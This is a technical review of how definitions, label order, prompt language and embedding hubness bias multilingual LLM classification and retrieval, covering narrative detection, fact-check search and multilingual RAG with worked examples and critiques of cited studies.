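α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If annotators disagree on 30% of paragraphs and would disagree on 50% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

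| Language | Alpha for sub-narratives | Alpha for narratives | Labels per test article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.642 | 0.736 | 2.38 |
| Russian | 0.415 | 0.427 | 3.05 |
| English | 0.388 | 0.499 | 3.08 |
| Portuguese | 0.385 | 0.461 | 4.02 |
| Hindi | 0.379 | not given | 1.34 |

Agreement on sub-narratives is below the usual recommended minimum of 0.667 in every language. The final labels should be better than these figures suggest, because the curators reviewed them afterwards. Piskorski and colleagues note that agreement was higher than on earlier tasks of similar difficulty.

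Bulgarian's high alpha probably has causes other than clearer articles. Each language had its own team, and staff from an outside company, DataBee, helped with the Bulgarian annotation. More similar training or habits within one team would raise alpha just as clearer articles would. Alpha also varies by topic: for English sub-narratives, it was 0.457 on the war and 0.283 on climate.

Much of the disagreement was over fine distinctions. When two annotators chose different sub-narratives for a paragraph, both choices belonged to the same narrative 67% of the time. Annotators also often mixed up two sub-narratives from different narratives, "Ukraine is a puppet of the West" and "The West does not care ...". The guidelines eventually included a rule to choose the first when Ukraine was the subject and the second when the West was. The rule is workable, but it is a convention, so a model that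 hasn't been given it will make "mistakes" that many careful readers would also make.

The uneven number of labels distorts comparisons between languages in a different way. The contest's F1 score penalizes missing labels as well as wrong ones, so a program that gives one correct label per article scores 1.0 on an article with one true label and 0.4 on an article with four. Such a program would score far higher in Hindi than in Portuguese, even if it handled both languages equally well. Anyone comparing languages on this collection should at least compare articles with the same number of labels.

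### Changing what a definition means

Few studies separate the effect of a definition's meaning from the effect of its phrasing. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues did so in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) for four kinds of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context. For each kind, they took three concepts from earlier research. "Linguistic bias", for example, could mean loaded word choice ("crushed a mob"), grammar that hides who acted ("Disability benefits were cut") or demeaning labels ("junkies"). They wrote a short and a long definition of each concept, 24 in all. The long definitions added explanation and examples without changing the concept.

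The researchers recruited 354 people in the United States and randomly assigned each person one definition for each kind of bias. Each person rated six of 300 English news articles on a scale from 1 to 6, and also rated their own confidence. Four language models then rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions. The table shows the largest difference in average rating that a change of concept produced.

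| Who rated | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The choice of concept affected the models' ratings more than people's in every case except Llama's on gender bias, where Llama gave nearly every article the lowest score. For linguistic bias, the share of variation in ratings explained by the choice of concept (eta squared, or η²) was 4.4% among people and between 14% and 35% among the models. Differences in average rating are a fairer comparison, because people's disagreement with one another lowers their η².

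Definition length hardly mattered. Among people, long definitions noticeably raised ratings only for linguistic bias, from 3.24 to 3.50. Length had some small effects on the models' ratings, not always in the same direction.

The models' confidence stayed nearly constant while their ratings shifted, so it could not be used to detect the shifts. People's confidence varied more, but it wasn't a good guide to reliability either, since confident people gave more extreme ratings without agreeing more with one another. Checking one model against another would not have helped much, because GPT-4o and Claude agreed closely, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 across articles, while the models' correlations with people were only 0.26 to 0.51.

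A model that gives different answers under the two definitions is working as intended, because an article can be full of loaded verbs and contain no slurs. People's answers may have shifted less because they partly ignored the definition and relied on their own idea of bias. Wessel and colleagues also chose definitions as far apart as they could defend, so smaller edits would probably have smaller effects. The shifts become a problem when two teams both publish a figure for "linguistic bias" and nobody checks whether they meant the same thing.

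The same could easily happen with narratives. Suppose one team defines "Sanctions imposed by Western countries will backfire" as any claim that sanctions cost the West money, while another requires a claim that they hurt the West more than Russia. A plain report about rising heating bills counts for the first team but not the second. Both teams could publish charts under the same heading and reach different conclusions about the same newspaper.

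Wessel and colleagues found that the definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale, except for context bias. A pipeline could therefore work well on obvious propaganda while its results on ordinary news depend heavily on who wrote the definitions. The study covers only English articles, American raters and four models, two of them small. The researchers have not yet tried larger open models or other languages.

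Fraile-Hernández and colleagues ran a test closer to the SemEval list. They gave models the narrative titles alone, the original human-written descriptions, or descriptions written by language models. The human descriptions worked best overall, while the machine-written ones often lowered accuracy because they subtly changed the framing. Larger models were less sensitive to such changes.

The Dipromats annotators had used those same human descriptions, so a model with the same text in its prompt was more likely to reach the same answers. A machine-written description can score lower because it is worse or because it defines the category differently. The test is useful for finding which wording best reproduces the annotators' decisions, but it can't show which wording is fairest.

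### The order of the labels

Even when every definition stays the same, the order in which a prompt lists them can change the answer. Suppose a model gives each label k a score sₖ. A standard formula, which Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, use in their own classifier, turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

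The order of the labels can change the scores, even though the formula itself doesn't depend on order. A language model computes the scores from the whole prompt, including the position of each label, and some models favour early labels while others favour late ones.

In an invented example with two labels, "Sanctions will backfire" would score 2.0 on content alone and "The West is weak" would score 1.8, but the model adds 0.4 to whichever label comes first. If "Sanctions will backfire" is first, the scores are 2.4 and 1.8, and its probability is 0.65. If it is second, the scores are 2.0 and 2.2, and its probability falls to 0.45, so the other label wins. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55, the same as without the added 0.4.

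Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) used this kind of averaging in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*. They had three small open models sort tweets about disasters with the labels in every possible order, then reported the average score and its spread. One task had three labels, such as "Donations and volunteering", and therefore six orders. When told to reason step by step, Llama3 had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points on English tweets but more than 6 on Spanish and Italian ones. Mistral's spread was between 1.6 and 2.4 points in all three languages.

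So label order can matter more outside English, at least for some models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the English tweets were about floods and the others were about earthquakes. Still, a team that tested label order only in English would have underestimated its effect on Llama3.

Salemi and colleagues also tried having the model summarise each tweet and then use the summary as a hint. This cut Llama3's spread on Spanish and Italian tweets to below 3 points, but Gemma's stayed above 7 points on the same tweets.

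Averaging over every order is practical only for short lists. The 11 war narratives and "Other" can be arranged in about 479 million ways. Rotating the list requires only twelve orders and puts each label in each position once. This evens out bias toward particular positions, but each label mostly keeps the same neighbours, so narratives with similar meanings could still affect each other.

Another option is a classifier that is unaffected by the order of the labels. Maheshwari and Raina built one by leaving out the part of the model that records position. It compares the text with all the labels at once, and shuffling them leaves every probability unchanged. With 680 million parameters, it beat a Llama model of about a billion parameters that had not been trained for the task on all eight test collections. But after fine-tuning, the Llama model was more accurate on all eight. The classifier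 also assigns only one label per text and was built for one-word topics such as "sport", so it would need substantial changes to handle an article with four narratives.

### Translating the labels

The contest's labels are in English, but about 78% of the articles in its classification task are not. Piskorski and colleagues describe four classification systems that translated the articles to remove this mismatch, and none that translated the category list. One team, Irapuarani, compared three approaches and found that translating the texts gave the most consistent labels across languages, although its official scores were low, between 0.11 and 0.23.

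These results don't show whether translated labels would work better, because the teams changed the language of the articles but kept the labels in English. Translating the labels might bring them closer to the wording of the articles, and the effect might depend on how detailed the prompt is.

Translation can also change what a label means. "Overpraising" and "Discrediting" express judgements that a translator might soften or strengthen. Even the word "war" can cause problems. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* reports that media in Russia were barred within 48 hours from calling the events a war, and that state outlets spoke of a "special operation". A search query using a Russian label with the ordinary word for war might therefore find sentences from independent outlets more easily than sentences from state media. An English label would reduce this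 difference, which could be good or bad.

A useful experiment would test the same articles with the English list and with two independent translations of it into the articles' language. If the two translations' results differ from each other as much as they differ from the English results, wording is enough to explain the change. If both differ from the English results in the same way, language is the more likely cause.

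### Would clearer prompts solve the problem?

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this sensitivity arises because many experiments use prompts that never state the task or list the possible answers. They compared ten such minimal prompts with ten clear ones for each of seven datasets. They used five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions.

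On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percentage points between minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 points between clear ones. Adding two worked examples for each category was the most reliable improvement overall.

The label probabilities help explain why. With minimal prompts, the labels often received probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, because the model assigned most of the probability to other continuations. In many experiments, researchers ignore this and pick the more probable label. If "positive" has a probability of 0.000002 and "negative" has 0.000001, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 67% and 33%, which makes a choice between two very unlikely words look like a moderately confident answer.

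Even in this study, clear prompts were not always better than minimal ones. They did worse for every model on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Pecher and colleagues conclude that clear instructions are not enough on their own.

Pecher and colleagues' argument is a good objection to experiments with vague prompts, but it can't explain the main results on definitions and order. Wessel and colleagues gave the models instructions, a rating scale and a full definition, and the ratings still changed, even with longer definitions. Salemi and colleagues also defined their categories, and label order still affected the results. Pecher and colleagues did not test detailed label descriptions, through which the SemEval list and bbStar's table have most of their effect.

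Worked examples may also be less helpful for narratives. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues found that a few examples often lowered accuracy. This may be because sentiment and emotion are familiar categories, whereas two or three articles can give a misleading idea of a narrative as broad as "Discrediting the West, Diplomacy".

Clear prompts therefore reduce accidental differences between phrasings that were meant to be equivalent. Someone still has to decide what "backfire" should mean, and the better a model follows instructions, the more the results depend on that person's decision.

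### Lists written by models

Writing a category list by hand is slow, but a language model can do it. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that builds a taxonomy from customer feedback. A language model extracts short passages and labels what each is about. If the feedback is in several languages, the model also translates everything into one language at this step. The system then groups similar passages, turns the groups into topics with definitions, and arranges the topics into levels. It also adds catch-all topics for vague complaints.

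The system scores its own topics on three measures. Exclusivity is 100 × (1 − the average cosine similarity between topics), so it is high when topics are distinct. Exhaustivity is the percentage of extracted passages whose cosine similarity to some topic is at least 0.65. Granularity measures how specific the topics are. If a score is too low, the system regroups the passages and tries again. On shopping reviews, financial complaints and technical questions, it beat the best earlier methods by an average of 11.8 points on exclusivity, 20.5 on exhaustivity and 15.7 on granularity.

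These measures suit customer complaints better than political claims. As in bbStar's search, opposing claims about one subject, such as "sanctions work" and "sanctions backfire", can have very similar embeddings. If a list contains only "sanctions backfire", a passage arguing that sanctions work could pass the 0.65 threshold and count as covered. If the list contains both, their similarity lowers exclusivity, and the system responds by making fewer, broader groups, which could merge the two claims. TaxCE marks topics as positive, negative or neutral, which might keep some opposites apart, but those marks describe a customer's attitude to a product, not which side of a war an article supports.

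Cultural skew could enter earlier and be harder to notice. If the model translates a Hindi phrase into the nearest familiar English idea, every later step works with the English idea. Exhaustivity would not reveal the loss, because it compares the topics with the passages that the model extracted and translated, and anything the model missed or lost in translation is absent from both. A grouping step that looks for dense clusters may also miss a claim that is common in one language but rare in the whole collection.

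The risk of cultural skew is inferred from the design, since Mukku and colleagues did not set out to measure it. The closest evidence is Fraile-Hernández and colleagues' finding that models subtly changed the framing when rewriting only the descriptions in an existing list. A model that also chooses the categories has more room to change the framing. One check is to build a separate list from each language's texts, translate only the finished lists, and have people who know each country's media look for claims that appear in one list but not the others.

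### Why keep a fixed list

A category list written by people reflects their viewpoint, as the SemEval list clearly does, but anyone can inspect it. A reader can see within a few minutes that the SemEval list has no entry for "sanctions work". If a model instead writes a free-form description of each article, the same slant may be spread over thousands of descriptions, and finding it would require a systematic study.

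Fixed lists also make results comparable. The contest could rank 28 classification teams because they all used the same categories. Annotators could measure their agreement, find the pairs of categories that were easy to confuse and write rules for telling them apart. With free descriptions, someone would first have to decide whether "the West is losing interest" and "support for Kyiv is fading" are the same narrative, which would amount to making a category list.

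The main objection is that news changes. Piskorski and colleagues accept that narrative taxonomies have to grow as events unfold, and suggest that programs might help find new entries. Adding entries breaks comparisons over time unless each version has a number and someone relabels a sample of old articles with the new version. Relabeling a sample takes much less work than annotating the whole collection again.

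Wessel and colleagues recommend publishing the exact definitions and running the model with at least two for each category. For a news pipeline, the second definition could come from an analyst who disagrees politically with whoever wrote the first. Articles that keep their label under both definitions are fairly safe to count. A person should review the rest, along with a sample from "Other" in each language, since articles that belong to categories missing from the list will be there.

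## Searching for earlier fact-checks in 20 languages

The SemEval contest did not settle how much the language of a prompt matters. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) tested this on a different task in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*. They also counted how often searches returned the same few items.

The task is to find out whether someone has already checked a rumour. False claims cross borders, so a fact-checker in Slovakia may spend a day on one that a colleague in Spain debunked last month. The usual pipeline first retrieves the checked claims closest to a social media post. A language model then labels each one as relevant or not with a yes or no.

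The test material comes from MultiClaim, a collection of 206,000 fact-checks in 39 languages and 28,000 posts. For *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) had six people judge 16,000 post-claim pairs, with posts in 20 languages. In half of the pairs, the post and the claim are in the same language. The annotators counted a claim as relevant if the post implied it and the fact-check would help to verify the post. They judged only 16% of the pairs relevant. The embedding model multilingual-e5-large had selected the claims for each post, so the pairs can test the second step of the pipeline but don't include any claims that this model missed.

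### Translating the instructions

For the first experiment, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate the English instructions into the other 19 languages and Chinese, giving 21 versions in total. Native or proficient speakers reviewed the translations. Six open models then judged all the pairs with four styles of prompt: a bare question, a question with a description of the task, a description with ten labelled examples, and a request to reason step by step.

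The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant pairs, which gives the smaller group as much weight as the larger. If 16 of 100 pairs are relevant, a model that always answers "no" is right 84% of the time. Its F1 is 91 for the irrelevant pairs and 0 for the relevant ones, so its macro F1 is about 46.

The table shows the results for pairs in a single language, averaged over the 20 languages. The first number is the score with English instructions, and the number in brackets is the change when the instructions were in the language of the post.

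| Model | Bare question | With description | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 69.70 (−6.01) | 77.81 (−1.50) | 70.70 (+0.76) | 83.07 (−6.31) |
| Qwen3 14B | 73.40 (−9.23) | 77.08 (+3.19) | 74.72 (+0.39) | 85.15 (−4.82) |
| Gemma3 12B | 56.44 (−3.67) | 58.72 (+6.36) | 70.07 (+0.26) | 58.90 (+1.99) |
| Gemma3 27B | 59.35 (+1.64) | 55.54 (+10.85) | 72.72 (+0.83) | 52.41 (+5.60) |
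| Llama3.1 8B | 50.46 (−1.55) | 71.13 (−7.20) | 51.12 (+4.41) | 67.18 (−2.34) |
| Llama3.1 70B | 73.97 (−5.18) | 74.38 (+0.48) | 54.04 (+0.67) | 75.48 (−1.98) |

Qwen3 14B lost 9.23 points on average, but the loss varied widely by language. Burmese lost 43.63 points, Thai 29.16 and Korean 22.21, together about half of the total loss. The median loss among languages other than English was only about four points. Scarce training data can't fully explain the losses, because Polish lost almost 20 points and Spanish 13.

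Qwen3 14B could read the posts. With English instructions, it scored 83.0 on Thai, its best language, and 73.3 on Burmese. With Burmese instructions, its Burmese score fell to 29.7, which is worse than always answering "no". A score that low means the model was accepting many irrelevant claims. Consistent with this, when Burmese posts were paired with Malay claims, Burmese instructions cut the share of irrelevant claims that the model rejected by 54 percentage points.

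Adding a description of the task fixed most of this, reducing the Burmese loss to about 10 points and the Thai loss to 3, and turning the average change into a gain. The question "Is the claim relevant?" is vague, and clarifying it seems to have mattered most in the languages where the model was weakest.

Gemma3 27B gained 10.85 points, but from a poor starting score, so the gain may not show a bias against English. The English description had lowered Gemma's score compared with the bare question. Even after the gain, Gemma reached only 66.4, while Qwen3 14B reached 80.3 with the same kind of prompt.

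Vykopal and colleagues conclude that descriptions and examples both reduce language bias, but the evidence is better for examples. Gains in some languages cancel losses in others when averaged, so an average change near zero can hide large changes in individual languages. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, was 8.09 points with the bare question, 7.18 with a description and 4.09 with examples. A description therefore removed the average disadvantage of translated instructions, but results in individual languages still changed almost as much as with the bare question.

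A steady score isn't always a good sign, either. When the prompts included examples, translating the instructions hardly changed Llama3.1 70B's average score, but the examples had already lowered its score with English instructions from 74 to 54.

Qwen3 8B also has a reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem before answering. Turning it on raised the bare-question score from 69.70 to 77.19 and reduced the loss due to translated instructions from 6.01 points to 2.50. Without reasoning, the model rejected 35 percentage points fewer irrelevant claims with Thai instructions than with English ones. Reasoning cut that gap to 5 points, but the gap for Burmese fell only from 32 to 28.

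No post or claim in the collection is in Chinese, so testing Chinese instructions isolates the effect of the instruction language. With a bare question, Qwen3 14B scored 20.46 points lower with Chinese instructions than with English ones, and Qwen3 8B scored 18.40 points lower. This is surprising because Alibaba, a Chinese company, makes both models. When the prompt included ten examples, both did slightly better in Chinese than in English, so a shortage of Chinese training data probably doesn't explain the loss. The training that teaches models to follow instructions may rely more on English, which Vykopal and colleagues suggest as part of their explanation.

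Their broader conclusion that most models perform best in English holds for the instructions but not for the posts and claims. With English instructions and scores averaged across all four prompt styles, only Llama3.1 70B scored highest on English pairs. The other five models scored higher on Arabic pairs than on English ones. Each language has its own posts, and some sets are easier, so this doesn't mean that the models know Arabic better. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues had already found that differences between languages persisted after they translated everything into English.

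When the post and the claim are in different languages, a developer has to choose which language to use for the instructions. With a bare question, using the post's language lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and using the claim's language lowered them by 1.5. Part of that difference arises because the claim was in English in seven of the 20 language combinations, so using the claim's language meant the instructions stayed in English.

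With most of these models, a team working in Burmese or Thai would do best to keep the instructions in English and describe the task fully. Translating the posts and claims into English is also worth trying, because Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues found that it generally helped the models they tested, especially for languages with little training data. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is a leading commercial system. Larger current models probably lose less performance, and a team can check that in an afternoon by running the same few hundred pairs with both sets of instructions.

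### What the search put first

The second experiment tested the retrieval step on 1,239 post-claim pairs from MultiClaim. Two embedding models, Multilingual E5 and T5, ranked the claims for each post by cosine similarity. Success at k is the share of posts with a correct claim among the top k ranked claims.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 36.7% | 64.4% | 74.0% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
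| Multilingual E5 | 38.8% | 63.4% | 74.4% | 82.9% | 88.5% |

The figures for k = 1 are probably too low. A claim counts as correct only if a professional fact-checker linked it to the post, and fact-checkers link only a few posts to each article. *MultiClaimNet* (Panchendrarajan, Míguez Pérez and Zubiaga) notes that the same claims recur across platforms and languages. A search that returns a Portuguese fact-check of the right rumour could therefore score zero because the label points to a Spanish one. The steep rise between k = 1 and k = 3 is consistent with near-duplicates of the labelled claim often ranking first.

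This experiment may also show little about language, because the search probably used English translations. MultiClaim includes an English translation of every text, and the readable claims in the published list of frequent results are all in English. The T5 retriever also performed nearly as well as a multilingual model, although it was built for English.

The item that Multilingual E5 ranked first most often was a fragment of JavaScript, which ranked first for 12 posts and in the top 20 for 159. It looks like the standard code for embedding Facebook content, presumably left over from copying a web page into the database. A Google Drive link ranked first for five posts, and links to Facebook, Instagram and web archives appeared repeatedly in the top 20.

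Similarity scores were only a weak warning sign. When the fragment ranked first, its score averaged 0.811, near the bottom of Multilingual E5's range for top results (about 0.8 to 1.0), so it seems to have ranked first when nothing else matched well. A minimum score slightly above 0.81 would have removed many of these hits, but the same threshold would not transfer to T5, whose top scores ranged from 0.6 to 1.0.

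Vykopal and colleagues then had language models filter the results. With Qwen3 8B, the top remaining claim was correct for 63.1% of posts, up from 38.8%. A correct claim was in the top 20 for 88.5% of posts, so Qwen achieved about half of the improvement possible with a perfect filter. Gemma3 12B reached only 42.8%, and Llama3.1 8B reached 38.9%, practically no improvement. Vykopal and colleagues interpret the gain as a reduction in bias towards frequently retrieved claims. That is plausible, since any competent model should reject a piece of code, but to establish it they would need to count the repeated items again after filtering.

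### Hubs

A known property of embeddings could explain why one useless item matches so many posts. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counts how often each point in a dataset is among the k nearest neighbours of the others. With few dimensions, most points have similar counts. As the number of dimensions grows, a few points become neighbours of very many others. These points are called hubs, and the tendency to produce them is called hubness. Other points, called antihubs, are neighbours of few or no others.

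Hubs arise because distances become more alike in high dimensions. When all points are almost equally far apart, one slightly closer to the centre of the data is more likely to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. Radovanović and colleagues counted how often each of 10,000 random points appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others, then measured the skewness of those counts. Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and rises as a few points appear far more often than the rest. It was 0.121 in three dimensions, 1.541 in 20 and 5.445 in 100. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, though the effect tends to be weaker in real data than in random points because the dimensions of real data are related to one another.

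Antihubs may be the more serious problem for fact-checkers, because nobody notices when a sound fact-check is never retrieved. JavaScript in the results is at least visible, so someone will eventually notice it.

Most corrections lower the scores of fact-checks that are similar to posts in general. The correction in this invented example subtracts each fact-check's average similarity to 1,000 other posts from its score. The right answer is a fact-check about a vaccine for post 1 and one about a flood video for post 2.

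| Item | Post 1 | Post 2 | Average over other posts | Post 1, corrected | Post 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine fact-check | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Flood fact-check | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| JavaScript fragment | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The fragment ranks first in both searches before the correction, but afterwards each post gets the right fact-check. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) uses a more refined version of this idea for video search, where every method tested returned a few videos extremely often and others never. Another correction, mutual proximity, treats two items as close only if each is unusually close to the other. The free software package described in *scikit-hubness* (2019) measures hubness and includes several corrections.

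The benefits of correcting for hubs vary. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) applied one correction, mutual proximity, to embeddings of words that listeners used to describe piano performances. One of its measures is the share of places on the nearest-neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for every item to appear equally often. For an OpenAI embedding model, the correction lowered that share only from 25% to 21%, and precision fell on lists shorter than the neighbourhood size the correction was set for. In the fact-check collection, deleting code and bare links before the search would be simpler and safer. A correction is worth trying if hubs remain among the real claims.

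### Over-retrieved or simply common?

Vykopal and colleagues see the same bias in the topics of the retrieved claims. They used a program to sort the claims into 30 topics. The largest were COVID-19 testing with 170 claims, Ukraine with 139 and videos with 128, while the tenth largest had 106. They conclude that the search favours prominent themes, often regardless of the post's topic.

These counts can't support that conclusion without a baseline. Vykopal and colleagues say the leading topics are frequent in the collection. If many posts repeat COVID-19 rumours, even a perfect search would return many COVID-19 fact-checks. The best baseline is each topic's share of the correct answers, as in this invented example.

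| Topic | Share of the collection | Share of correct answers | Share of first results |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Floods | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Local elections | 5% | 6% | 3% |

COVID-19 has by far the most results, but exactly as many as it should. Comparing its results with the collection instead would wrongly suggest that the search returns 50% too many. The search actually returns too many results about floods and too few about local elections, and a list of the most frequent topics might omit both.

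The counts for single claims need the same care. After the JavaScript fragment, the most frequent first result was a claim about a new Australian law, which came first for six posts. Six other items came first for five posts each. If each of 1,239 posts were matched at random to one of 1,239 claims, four or five claims would come first for at least five posts by chance. Such repeats would be much less likely by chance in a larger database, but several posts can also share one correct fact-check. A claim about Justin Trudeau's brother came first for four posts with an average similarity of 0.946, which looks more like four good matches than a hub. The JavaScript fragment, however, is never a correct match, and random matching would produce 12 first places for one item only about once in a million such experiments.

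The study found a few clear cases of junk results being retrieved too often, but its evidence of a bias towards popular topics is weak. Reading the posts behind the 50 most frequent results and counting the wrong matches could settle much of the question.

Common topics can cause a separate problem. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) models the chance that the right document ranks first as falling exponentially with the number of rivals expected nearby. The chance is about 61% with an average of 0.5 rivals and 5% with three. In this model, a search may return many COVID-19 fact-checks and still miss the one that addresses the post. Hub corrections could make that worse. If many of the sample posts are about COVID-19, good fact-checks on the subject will have high average similarities, and the correction will push them down along with the irrelevant ones.

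### Later results

Other teams have found better ways to search MultiClaim. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a contest in which many of the 31 teams fine-tuned an embedding model and added a reranker. A paper from one of these teams, *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), reported 92% accuracy when the post and fact-check shared a language and 85% when they didn't. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) tested 283 language combinations and got its best results when a language model reranked the candidates, which is consistent with the gain from Qwen3 8B.

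Work from 2026 has mostly moved to related tasks. *Claim2Vec* (2026) introduced an embedding model for fact-checked claims that beat 14 others at grouping claims about the same facts, including groups that span several languages. The paper left the search for earlier fact-checks to future work. In the retrieval task of *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), systems must find the scientific paper behind an online claim. For the English version, *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned reranker raised the ranking score from 0.584 to 0.622, while the same kind of reranker without fine-tuning reached 0.595.

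*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) deals with a later step, judging whether a claim is true. Its score is the probability that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one. Averaged over eight models, the score was 0.870 in English and 0.820 in seven other languages. Mapping the models' internal representations of claims onto those of their English counterparts raised the score in the other languages to 0.853. When the researchers paired each claim with the wrong English one, it dropped to 0.621, so the improvement depended on matching meanings, not just on moving the representations closer to English.

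None of these results includes a count of repeated items. Such a count could use a stronger embedding model. Large recent models such as Octen-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b performed best in the reranking tests of *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026). Repeating the search with one of them, on the original texts and without the code and links, would show whether real claims also become hubs and whether the antihubs are concentrated in particular languages.

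## Question answering over Wikipedia in many languages

In the fact-check study, a count of popular topics meant little without knowing how many of the right answers were about those topics. Counting languages has the same problem. If a search over Wikipedia returns mostly English passages, the search may favour English, or English Wikipedia may contain the answer more often. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2025, and three of the main papers in the dispute used nearly the same set-up.

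All three took their questions from MKQA, a set of 10,000 English questions with professional translations into many languages. They used the roughly 2,800 questions for which another dataset, KILT, records the Wikipedia page that contains the answer. The embedding model BGE-M3 searched Wikipedia in up to 13 languages and picked 50 passages, a reranker reordered them, and the top five went to a language model.

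In the papers, an answer's score is the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences that the answer contains. If the reference answer is "Maïwenn", the five sequences are Maï, aïw, ïwe, wen and enn. An answer spelled "Maiwenn" contains only the last two and scores 40%, while one written in Korean letters scores zero. Scores are therefore hard to compare between languages, especially languages with different scripts.

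### Translating a passage to see how far it rises

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, started from the idea that translation changes a passage's language but not its content. If a passage climbs the ranking once it is in the query's language, its original language was probably holding it back. For each question, their measure adds up how far the translated passages rise and divides by how far they could have risen:

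rise(d) = max(old rank of d − new rank of d, 0)

score = 100 × Σ rise(d) / Σ (old rank of d − 1)

One of their Korean questions is when slavery was abolished in the British Caribbean. An English passage with the answer ranked 34th, but rose to 2nd when translated into Korean. The other two passages in this table are invented.

| Passage | Old rank | New rank | Rise | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
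| English, with the answer | 34 | 2 | 32 | 33 |
| Japanese | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| French | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

The score for this question would be 100 × 34/46, or about 74. Park and Lee average such scores over all questions.

Park and Lee also translated the passages into languages other than the query's to see which language helped most. For Korean questions, translating into Korean scored 42.2 and into English 44.4, averaged over three embedding models. No other language scored above 38.2. English also scored higher than the query's language for French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish questions, and about the same for Chinese and Japanese. They concluded that retrievers favor both the query's language and languages with plenty of training data, above all English.

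Any reshuffling of the passages produces a positive score, because a fall in rank counts as zero. A random reordering of 50 passages would score 34 on average. The scores for languages other than English and the query's own lie between 33 and 40, so only the differences between languages are informative.

Some of those differences may come from the translator. Park and Lee used a small translation model, which may well write better English than Korean. They repeated the test on 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the translator, looking only at the top ten passages. Korean then scored higher than English for Korean questions, 47.2 to 42.6, but English still scored higher for French and Spanish questions. Bad translations can also raise a passage's rank without making it more relevant. One Japanese passage about baseball became "Changing the line-up" repeated over and over, and rose from 31st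 to 5th for a question about basketball free throws.

To validate their measure, Park and Lee report a correlation of 0.986 between a language's average score and its share of the retrieved passages. But if English passages are common in the results because English Wikipedia has the answers, a score that tracks their share so closely may reflect where the answers are rather than a preference for English.

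### What the reranker keeps

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) looked at the next step, where a reranker cuts the 50 passages to five. With a reranker from the same family as BGE-M3, passages in English or the query's language filled most of the five places. The paper gives their combined share as "more than 70%" in its introduction and "around 60%" in its results.

Another figure in the paper is more consistent with 60% than with 70%. The authors use entropy to measure how evenly the chosen passages are spread over the 13 languages. With natural logarithms, entropy ranges from 0 when all the passages are in one language to 2.56 when every language is equally common. They report 2.03, but entropy could not exceed about 1.82 if two languages held 70% of the passages.

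Even the 60% isn't entirely due to the reranker. In Park and Lee's figures for the same kind of search, English and the query's language already made up about 45% of the 50 passages on average.

To estimate how much this lowers performance, Wang and colleagues compared the pipeline with an "oracle", an idealised version that always uses the best language. They grouped the 50 passages by language, used the reranker to select up to five in each language, and had the language model answer once per language. The oracle's score is the score of the best answer.

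| Language model | BGE reranker | Qwen3 reranker | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.7 | 44.9 | 61.3 |

Part of the gap of nearly 15 points arises because the oracle takes the best of several answers to each question, while the pipeline produces only one. Suppose six sets of passages each led to the right answer 30% of the time, independently of one another. Taking the best of the six answers would be right 88% of the time, even though no set was better than any other. Real answers to the same question are far from independent, so the inflation is smaller than that, but Wang and colleagues don't measure it. They could measure it by splitting the same 50 passages into random groups of the same sizes, ignoring language, and again taking the best answer. Only the part of the gap that the random groups didn't reproduce would have to do with language.

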